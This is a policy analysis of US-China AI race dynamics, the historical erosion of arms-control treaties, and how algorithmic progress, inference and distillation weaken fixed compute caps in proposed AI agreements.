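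*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) gives the most detailed argument that the real contest is a trust dilemma. It accepts two premises from people who want the United States to race, and argues that they make racing self-defeating. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Such an advantage requires a sudden leap in capability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. The other premise is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their survival.

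If both premises are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways Washington might avoid an attack. Beijing might not grasp what was at stake, but then Washington would have no Chinese project to race against. Washington might hide its progress, but a project this large would show up in energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Or Beijing might hold off because it expected to win, but that implies a close race with no time to spare for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the case for racing made by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war and that the United States could then force Beijing to accept its terms without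 unacceptable losses.

Even if the project survives, a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. The sudden leap that would bring military dominance would also leave developers the least time to work out how to control the system. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory would probably destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

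They conclude that each government would rather see both hold back than race and win. In their example, each government gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches their definition of a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff is read first.) With these payoffs, a government should hold back unless it is more than 89% sure that the other will race. This trust dilemma is much more forgiving than the example with K = 3, where a suspicion of just over 20% is enough to start a race.

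Much therefore depends on how much governments prefer mutual restraint to victory, and the argument relies on the second premise more than it seems to. Katzke and Futerman say that a "non-negligible" chance of war, lost control or political breakdown is enough to make both sides prefer restraint. This follows if governments want only security, because victory then offers them nothing that mutual restraint doesn't. But a government that values victory at 12, mutual restraint at 10 and disaster at 0 will race against a cautious rival unless it puts the risk of disaster above one in six. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation leading in AI "wins", which suggests that his government cares about coming first.

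Katzke and Futerman also show that fear alone can start a race. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States regards Chinese dominance and human extinction as equally bad, it will build. An agreement would prevent this only if it brought the perceived risk of China building superintelligence below 10%.

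In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a trust dilemma, restraint is rational for a government that expects the other to hold back, but racing is just as rational for one that doesn't. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, restraint is rational only if each side can detect violations quickly enough. In both cases, a government needs some reason to believe the other side will comply.

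### Different beliefs, hidden information and more players

Suppose American leaders think K is 3 and Chinese leaders think it is 2. Chinese leaders then expect to do better by racing, whatever the United States does. If American leaders know this, they will race too, although they would have preferred mutual restraint. One government's low estimate of the danger is enough to turn a trust dilemma into a race.

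According to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026), American AI leaders think AI may soon improve itself faster than humans can control. Chinese companies think that point is a long way off. Policymakers in Beijing seem to agree, and worry more about deepfakes, social unrest and what chatbots say about Taiwan. An agreement could still be possible, because a government that thinks superintelligence is remote should also see less to gain from cheating. But such a government has little reason to accept intrusive inspections or stop trying to catch up.

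Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build these perceptions into a model in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if they fear a loss of control enough, and both race if they fear it too little. Levels of fear in between can produce a trust dilemma. They can also produce what the paper calls "subversion", where the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, but much of their evidence concerns researchers and the American public. A companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, *The Selfish Moratorium*, concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still expect the benefits of racing to exceed the costs.

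Greater fear of a race can make an agreement harder to sustain. Gan tests a scenario in which a race beginning at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to retaliate isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and at Gan's baseline monitoring cost an agreement is viable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Fear could also restrain the follower, which faces the same danger. Sytsma and Moon find that fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but that stopping a state whose aim is to reach AGI first still requires detection.

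The simple games also assume that each government knows what the other stands to gain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains that rivals can't solve this problem just by talking, because each has private information about its strength and resolve and can gain by misrepresenting it. A government close to a breakthrough would want to appear far from one, so its rivals have little reason to believe its assurances. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made the sceptics' case in September 2026: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Sytsma and Moon add that a government which can't see what its own AI companies are doing can't prove its compliance to anyone else. They therefore regard domestic compute registers, licences and audits as part of preparing for an agreement.

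Trust is harder with more players. If a government sees a 5% chance that its only rival will race, it can hold back even in the example with K = 3, where it tolerates a risk of up to 20%. With five such rivals acting independently, the chance that at least one races is 23%, which is above that limit. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model by arguing that the necessary chips and talent are highly concentrated. That fairly describes the frontier today, but it may not stay true for the decades an agreement is meant to last.

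The balance of power between the parties can also shift. If one country in the first repeated game grows stronger, so that its payoff from a race rises from 1 to 2, it loses less from a collapse, and the longest lag at which it will comply falls from 6.6 years to 3.8. Fearon's 1995 article describes a danger on the other side, that a declining state may prefer a confrontation now to a worse position later because a rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. An American government that expected China to catch up during a pause would face this choice, even if China had kept every rule.

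In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon identified another difficulty. Governments that care more about the future are easier to hold to an agreement, because later punishment matters more to them. But they also bargain harder over its terms, because they will have to live with them for longer. Suppose one version of a compute cap would give a country an extra 0.5 a year. With δ = 0.9 this is worth 5 in total, and with δ = 0.99 it is worth 50, enough to justify years of holding out. For AI, the obvious point of contention is who stays ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

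## How does compliance erode without an open breach?

Real agreements usually decay in small steps, although the game models treat compliance as all or nothing. Governments shift their effort to activities the agreement doesn't restrict, declare less than they have, hide a forbidden programme behind a permitted one, or let their reporting lapse. National regulators yield to the firms they oversee. An agreement can lose much of its effect in these ways while every party still claims to comply.

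### Warships between the world wars

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets to avoid an arms race that none of them wanted to pay for. The treaty mainly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of them each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start building one for ten years. Aircraft carriers had separate tonnage limits. All other warships were limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could build as many of them as it liked.

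The competition moved to cruisers, the next size down from battleships. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, cites the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who judged that the conference ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament of one important class of ship. Japan's new cruisers were faster and more heavily gunned than the American ones, and its navy intended them as substitutes for the battleships it could not have. The treaty also encouraged navies to build aircraft carriers because they had nearly filled their battleship quotas but barely touched their carrier quotas, as the US Navy historians Somogyi and Blanton (2022) explain in *The Washington Naval Treaty*.

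All of this was lawful, but it meant the treaty restrained naval competition less than its limits on battleships suggested. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on disarmament, calls the ten-year "naval holiday" a fiction because the rivalry continued in cruisers and submarines. That is too harsh, since by the blog's own figures the United States alone gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, and a cruiser can't do everything a battleship can.

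Closing the gap took eight years. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because France and Italy stayed away and the others couldn't agree on how to divide the lighter tonnage. The three largest navies accepted cruiser quotas in London in 1930. The table shows the total tonnage each could have. The 1930 figures come from EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

| | Capital ships (1922) | Aircraft carriers (1922) | Cruisers (1922) | Heavy and light cruisers (1930) |
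|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | No limit | 323,500 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | No limit | 339,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | No limit | 208,850 |

Circumvention of this kind breaks no rule, so stopping it requires a new one, and the states that benefit from the gap usually have to agree to it. They may refuse. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use technology, decides by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that critics accuse Russia of undermining the arrangement by blocking updates to the control lists. A cap on training compute would leave similar gaps for inference and for better training methods, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI to keep advancing even under a low cap.

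Some navies also broke the limits they had accepted. The Washington treaty had no inspectors, and each government told the others the dimensions and standard displacement (roughly, weight without fuel) of its new ships. In the late 1920s, the Italian naval command wanted more armour than a cruiser could carry within the 10,000-ton limit, and approved a design it knew would be too heavy. The four Zara-class cruisers exceeded the limit by 13% to 17%.

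Japan's Myoko-class cruisers show how a smaller excess can arise. The original design met the limit exactly. According to Navypedia, a reference site on warships, the Naval Staff then insisted on torpedo tubes and more anti-aircraft guns, which the designers calculated would add about 500 tons. The finished ships were 980 tons over the limit. About half the excess came from a deliberate choice, and the rest may have come from poor estimation. A foreign government that weighed one of these ships would have struggled to show how much of the excess was intentional.

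In August 1936 a fuel tank exploded on the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, the heaviest of the Zara class, and the ship put into the British base at Gibraltar for repairs. Officials who examined it in dry dock concluded that it was over the treaty limit, but Britain made no formal complaint. By then the treaty had only four months left, so a complaint could have achieved little.

The treaty would run until 31 December 1936 and continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice, which would end it for all five. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline, according to the UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*. Many Japanese officers had resented the unequal ratio from the beginning, and Japan now demanded parity. The United States and Britain refused, Japan walked out of the next naval conference, and the treaty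 expired at the end of 1936.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of the treaties between the world wars, attributes the collapse to Japan's ambition for an empire, which the limits obstructed. Erosion had made the treaty less effective, but it ended because of a political decision, not because of the overweight cruisers.

Scholars agree less about whether the treaty left its more cautious members worse off. Costlow argues that the expectation of further agreements discouraged Britain and the United States from building even the ships they were allowed, which gave Japan an opening. According to the 1968 study, however, Americans were reluctant to pay for ships anyway, and the gap might have been wider without limits on Japanese construction.

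### A weapons programme behind civilian laboratories

Biological weapons are much easier to hide than cruisers, because making them takes much of the same equipment and expertise as making vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but allows work on dangerous microbes for medicine and defence.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons plant but could not prove it, and some Western scientists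 found the official explanation plausible.

Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's facilities. The visits stopped within a few years and never reached Russia's military laboratories. A wider attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Wasil and colleagues report that one American concern was that inspections could expose companies' proprietary information.

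The detection lag was more than 14 years, from the convention's entry into force to Pasechnik's defection. In the first example of the repeated game, an agreement could survive a lag of at most 6.6 years.

Outsiders also exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, which it pursued alongside a permitted civilian programme. An Iranian opposition group made it public in 2002. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the nuclear regime had an inspectorate that could turn the allegation into an official finding. The IAEA inspected, found Iran in violation and reported it to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions.

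Permitted work could also hide violations of an AI agreement, because the same data centre can train a permitted model one month and a forbidden one the next. Whistleblowers might not expose the violation. The Soviet case suggests that a closed state can keep even a very large workforce quiet for years, and an AI project would need far fewer people.

### Reports and inspections that lapse

A government can also stop providing evidence of compliance without rejecting a treaty's limits. The United States and Russia paused inspections under New START in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia later refused to resume them, and the treaty's joint commission did not meet after October 2021. The United States did not formally accuse Russia of non-compliance until January 2023. The next month President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments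 said they would still respect the limits on warheads and delivery systems, but neither could send inspectors to check. New START went without inspections for almost six of its fifteen years.

Because there was a good reason for the original pause, it was hard to say when the lapse became a violation. Governments would have similar excuses under an AI agreement. One might suspend visits to its data centres after a cyberattack and keep finding reasons not to resume them.

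Other lapses are mostly missed deadlines. The Paris Agreement on climate change lets each country set its own target but requires a new plan every five years. The latest round was due in February 2025. By the end of September, fewer than a third of the parties had filed, although many more did so around the UN climate summit that November. The agreement has no penalty for filing late, but a delay matters if other governments are waiting to see a plan before they decide on their own. Under an AI agreement, a late report might cover a training run that had already finished.

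### When regulators give way

A state can also fail to comply even when its leaders want to. When China's central government fought smog between 2013 and 2017, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled air-quality monitors and delayed enforcement. Beijing rewarded local officials for growth and investment, so they had reason to protect the factories. This changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local governments. Companies were also responsible for the illegal production of CFC-11, a banned ozone-depleting gas, which scientists traced to eastern China.

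The same weakness appears in *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI. Its first phase, a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and require licences for models above a certain size. National regulators would enforce the rules and could shut down training runs or dissolve companies. They are meant to have "adequate independence from political decision-making". A red-teaming exercise, which looks for ways a plan could fail, tested the plan against China's political system and found four weak points.

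| Who weakens the treaty | Scenario | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Under pressure from officials and companies, it overlooks one under-reported training run, then others | Chinese regulators enforce existing AI rules selectively, in campaigns that follow state priorities |
| Local government | It shields a laboratory that brings growth and prestige, and manages or delays inspections | Hebei and Shandong did this for polluting industries |
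| Company | It keeps each project below the licensing threshold and combines the results later | The retailer Pinduoduo's apps exploited flaws in Android phones to collect user data, and its internal oversight was too weak to stop it |
| National government | Once China makes enough advanced chips itself, it loses a reason to comply; one power then backs a laboratory that skirts the rules, and the other follows | None from an AI treaty; the scenario is an inference from incentives |

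The scenarios are plausible, but nothing in the last column shows how likely they are. Most of the evidence concerns other industries, and smog is only a partial comparison. China has far fewer data centres able to train a leading model than polluting factories, so central inspectors could watch the data centres more easily. But Beijing may see an AI laboratory as essential to its rivalry with the United States, which it never did with a provincial steel mill. Sending central inspectors won't help if national leaders want the laboratory to succeed.

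China's civil nuclear industry is a more hopeful precedent. Its regulators are not independent, because they belong to Party-led ministries, but they work with IAEA inspectors and have a good record. In China, technical competence and outside access may therefore matter more than formal independence.

Regulators can give way in other political systems too. In the United States, the six companies in the White House accord are to hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to offend a client. Companies could also influence when an agreement ends. Finke studies *relaxation conditions*, which loosen an agreement's limits once the parties meet them. If a cap rose once experts judged AI safety research advanced enough, companies with money at stake would work hard to meet the condition, whatever its purpose. Finke adds that others might try to keep the limits in place when they are no longer necessary.

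### Why small violations go unanswered

Governments often know about small violations and do nothing. In the first example of the repeated game, a government's payoff is 3 a year while both sides comply and 1 a year in a race. If its only possible response is to abandon the agreement, it does better to tolerate any cheating that lowers its payoff by less than 2 a year. A rival can exploit this by adding small violations one at a time. If each one lowers the other side's payoff by 0.2 a year, then after nine of them the victim still gets 1.2, which is more than it would get in a race. It has lost nine-tenths of the agreement's benefit over a race, but abandoning the agreement would have left it worse off at every step.

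The Allies faced this problem after the First World War. Throughout the 1920s, Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles's limits on its armed forces. Allied inspectors and military attachés measured the violations with what the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study calls "remarkable accuracy". But the treaty's sanction was to occupy German frontier provinces, and some Allied governments, Britain's in particular, thought this too drastic for the offences and increasingly ignored it.

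Even a large violation can go unpunished if confronting the violator would damage something other governments value more. After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States privately raised the Soviet biological weapons programme with Moscow, partly because they did not want to weaken the reforming leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

Governments may also wait when the evidence is ambiguous, because a wrong accusation would damage the agreement and even a correct one might force them to reveal intelligence sources. But the suspicion remains if they say nothing. In the late 1920s and 1930s, American officers believed that Japan was secretly fortifying its Pacific islands, which the Washington treaty forbade. Japan let no naval observers in to check. Japanese records that researchers later examined did not support the charge, but by then the suspicion had helped convince Americans that Japan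 would not honour any treaty. So parties can lose trust in an agreement even when nobody has broken the rule in question, if a suspected party has no way to show that it complied.

Over time, governments may also come to treat a tolerated violation as normal. After Hitler openly rejected the Versailles limits in March 1935, Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that year instead of trying to restore them. The agreement allowed Germany a fleet 35% as large as Britain's. The 1968 study defends this as a "salvage operation", since some limit was better than none. But the new limit took Germany's refusal to obey the old ones as its starting point. Somogyi and Blanton describe a similar effect among the other naval powers later in the decade, when Italian battleships that exceeded the treaty limits encouraged France to exceed them too.

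### How much slack can an agreement afford?

Some tolerance is necessary, because honest parties make mistakes. Suppose an AI agreement covers 100 data centres, and each has a 1% chance in any year of misreporting its computing power by accident. The chance of at least one false report in a year is then 63%. If any false report counted as a breach and ended the agreement, the agreement would probably not last a year.

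The 1968 study makes a stronger case for tolerating some violations. It finds that violations of even the most frequently broken treaties between the wars did not suddenly change the balance of power. Germany's evasions were still too small in 1930 to threaten the former Allies. It attributes the failure of Versailles largely to France, whose insistence on absolute security left Germany with no interest in keeping the treaty. French intelligence also consistently overestimated the violations, which made French diplomats less willing to revise the terms.

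The study even finds no meaningful relationship between supervision and compliance. Versailles had elaborate inspections and many violations, while the naval treaties had no inspectors and, the study concludes, their signatories appear to have honoured them. It attributes the difference to how the treaties were made, since the victors imposed Versailles but the naval powers negotiated their limits freely. That probably did matter, but the Zara class shows that compliance with the naval treaties was worse than it looked. Inspectors find violations, so a treaty without inspectors will tend to have fewer on record.

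Parties can also agree on leeway in advance. The Washington treaty allowed navies to add up to 3,000 tons to an old battleship to protect it against aircraft and submarines. Unlike Italy's extra tonnage, this exception was public and had a fixed limit, so a navy that used it gave its rivals no reason to doubt its other declarations.

Under an AI agreement, a country slightly exceeding a compute cap would usually be less dangerous than inspectors losing access. A training run that exceeded the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft by 17%, the same margin by which the *Gorizia* exceeded its limit, would still use less than half the compute that trained DeepSeek-V3. But if a government keeps inspectors out of a large data centre, the other parties can't tell whether the overrun is 17% or a hundredfold.

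## Why does a fixed limit on AI weaken as the technology advances?

A compute cap can stop working even if nobody cheats. It limits the computing power used to train a model, but the danger comes from what the finished model can do. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training data and training methods, so the same capability takes less computing power to reach, a trend called algorithmic progress.

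Suppose a dangerous capability needs K times as much computing power as the cap allows, and methods become g times more efficient each year. After t years the capability needs only K/g^t times the cap. It comes within the cap when g^t = K, which happens after

t = ln K / ln g

years. With K = 100 and g = 3, that is 4.6/1.1, or about 4.2 years. With g = 10 it is two years. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to divide the cap by g every year. A stricter cap at the outset helps less than one might expect, because the time depends on the logarithm of K. At g = 3, a cap ten times lower lasts only 2.1 years longer.

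MIRI's draft treaty leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted and bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, a threshold 100 times higher. At g = 3, a run that nobody has to declare would therefore match today's 10^24 FLOP run after 4.2 years. By then, the 16 H100 chips that anyone may keep unmonitored would do in about a week what now takes them two years.

One real threshold already looks outdated. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less compute than this, many with far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Some of those models were small, so the disclosure doesn't show how much compute the largest ones needed.

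### How fast do methods improve?

Developers usually train a model first by pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and then by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of g, some for pretraining alone and some for the whole process. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to these estimates.

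| g | What the estimate covers | Years until a capability at 100 times the cap comes within it | Cap needed after three years to match 10^24 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Pretraining, small scale | 11.4 | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| 2.5 | Pretraining, largest scale | 5.0 | 6.4 × 10^22 |
| 3 | Pretraining, historical average | 4.2 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 3.5 | Whole process | 3.7 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| 10 | Whole process, a 2026 estimate | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10^21 |

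Figures near 3 are the most common. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two statistical estimates of about that size and a 2025 guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that nobody outside the companies has reliable data on how much computing power models have taken since 2024, so the recent value could be well above 3.

The first two rows differ because some improvements in AI methods save more computing power at larger scales, which matters for caps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform as well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding others from the literature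 brought the total to less than 100, while an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with scale. That advantage was about eightfold in a small experiment and, by extrapolation, about 350-fold at 2023 levels of computing power.

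If later advances follow this pattern, a secret project with a few chips will gain less from each new method than a leading laboratory would. A cap might even slow algorithmic progress, because researchers can't easily discover a method that helps only at a scale they aren't allowed to reach. This is the most encouraging evidence for a fixed cap, but it is limited. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and they did not study reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023. Their 2023 reference point is only about 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of MIRI's cap, so developers under that cap would keep all the gains found so far.

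### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* revealed how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's code after pretraining, measured by loss, which is lower for better predictions. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

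Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

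This doesn't mean that g has risen sevenfold, because loss also falls when a company uses more computing power. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part of it to automation. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years' worth of research at once and had spare chips to use it on. If so, the pace should slow again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

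For a treaty, gw's explanation is only mildly reassuring. If two years of improvements can arrive within a few months, a cap that the parties review every year or two could become far too high before anyone proposes lowering it.

AI systems that do AI research could raise g for longer. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would become self-sustaining, so that progress keeps accelerating even without more researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They roughly calculate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, but it has been rising. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has since investigated Anthropic from the inside and found capabilities advancing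 about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own research. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down.

Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress squares g, because two years of progress then fit into one. A g of 3 becomes 9, and a capability that starts at 100 times the cap comes within it after 2.1 years instead of 4.2. If the pace doubled every year, g would be 3 in the first year, 9 in the second and 81 in the third. The capability would then come within the cap after about 2.3 years, which nobody could have predicted from the first year's data.

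### What else gets past a training cap

Some capability comes from computing power used after training. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, which takes more computing power each time someone uses it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A gain of that size reduces K from 100 to 10 and halves the life of the cap. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for other models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that heavier reinforcement learning arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A cap on training can cover reinforcement learning but not inference, the computing a finished model uses. Ord, whose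 essays feature in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, thinks the shift to inference may end an era for AI governance.

Developers could also get around a cap on training through distillation, in which they train a small model on the answers of a stronger one. Under a cap, the strongest models would be those that predate it, and anyone allowed to run them could collect their answers as training data. The computing power used to produce the answers would count as inference rather than training, so the new model could stay under the cap while gaining some of the abilities of a model trained with much more computing power.

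Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they worked as efficiently as one machine. In practice, slow connections between sites waste much of that computing power, but better methods reduce the waste. Unlike distillation, such a run would break the cap, but the breach would be harder to detect because no single site is large enough to need monitoring.

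Better chips make a cap cheaper to exceed in secret, though they too leave what it permits unchanged. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Combined with g = 3, this cuts the cost of the chips needed for a given capability by a factor of about 4.5 a year. At that rate, a project that needs $100 million worth of chips today would need about $250,000 worth four years later.

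States outside the agreement benefit from all of this. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt on everyone else, the next closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took around four months. By Epoch AI's count, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At g = 3, a non-member that kept buying the same small share of those chips could do 7.5 times as much with each year's purchases as with the previous year's.

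### Lowering the cap and limiting chips

One remedy is to lower the cap by a factor of g each year. This is simple, and inspectors can count operations as before, but nobody knows g in advance. If the parties assume 3 and the true figure is 10, the cap will be 37 times too high after three years. If they assume 10 and the true figure is 3, it will be 37 times too low and will ban harmless work.

Monitoring also gets harder as the cap falls, because the clusters inspectors must watch shrink at the same rate, as Scher and colleagues point out. At g = 3, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. Eventually ordinary computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. If gains are smaller at small scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, later cuts could be smaller and ordinary computers would take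 longer to become dangerous.

Limiting chip production slows the spread of hardware. Consider a secret project that starts with a hundredth of the computing power it needs. If methods improve threefold a year, it closes the gap in 2.3 years when its chip supply grows with the market, and in 4.2 years when it can't get more chips. But the limit also leaves permitted uses of AI short of chips, and gives a state shut out of the supply a stronger reason to build its own factories. It doesn't affect chips already in private hands, so Scher and colleagues want governments to track down the existing stock. They argue that the risk depends on how many unmonitored chips there are, even if they make up a small share of the total.

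### Restricting research

Neither of those remedies changes g. The MIRI draft aims to reduce it by banning research into better general training methods. The ban is a response to both steady algorithmic progress and sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that a successful alternative to deep learning, the current method of training large networks, might need so much less computing power that a cap would barely constrain it. The draft's restrictions could expand to cover such alternatives.

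Even a partly effective ban would help. If it halved the pace of progress, g would fall from 3 to about 1.7, and a cap that would have lasted 4.2 years would last 8.4 years.

Governments would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would also confirm that developers used only approved methods, perhaps chosen from a list. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. This check works only on runs that inspectors see, so a state could develop a method in small, unrestricted experiments and save it for a breakout. This would be risky, since a method that works on a small model may work less well on a large one.

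Scher and colleagues consider the ban enforceable because so few people can do the work. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2025. OpenAI reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, so a secret programme may soon need few researchers and a lot of computing power. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference as well as training. Forbidden research is also hard to define, because a better way to select training data for a medical system may work just as well for a general one.

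Interviewing scientists and monitoring their work would give governments powers that they could turn against critics. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that the present course is worse for liberty, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They note that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, and suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. Their argument about liberty is persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but others will see a definite loss of freedom weighed against a speculative one. Nuclear secrecy is also an imperfect precedent, because governments ran that research from the beginning, whereas much AI research has been published openly and supports ordinary commercial products.

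The other objection to a research ban is that people would lose the benefits of the research. The draft exempts narrow applications but not general models, which are also useful and which better training methods make cheaper for everybody. These losses grow the longer the ban lasts. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. Much of the disagreement about research bans therefore depends on how likely people think extinction is, and a government that puts the chance at 0.1% is unlikely to sign.

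### Limiting capability instead of compute

A limit on what models can do would not need adjusting for g. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes such a limit for companies. Developers would agree on a level of pretraining loss and promise not to go below it until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Better methods and more computing power both reduce loss, so neither would get a developer around the limit.

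In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's loss figures and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. The table shows OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as IT之家 reports them from Kaplan's post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
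|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

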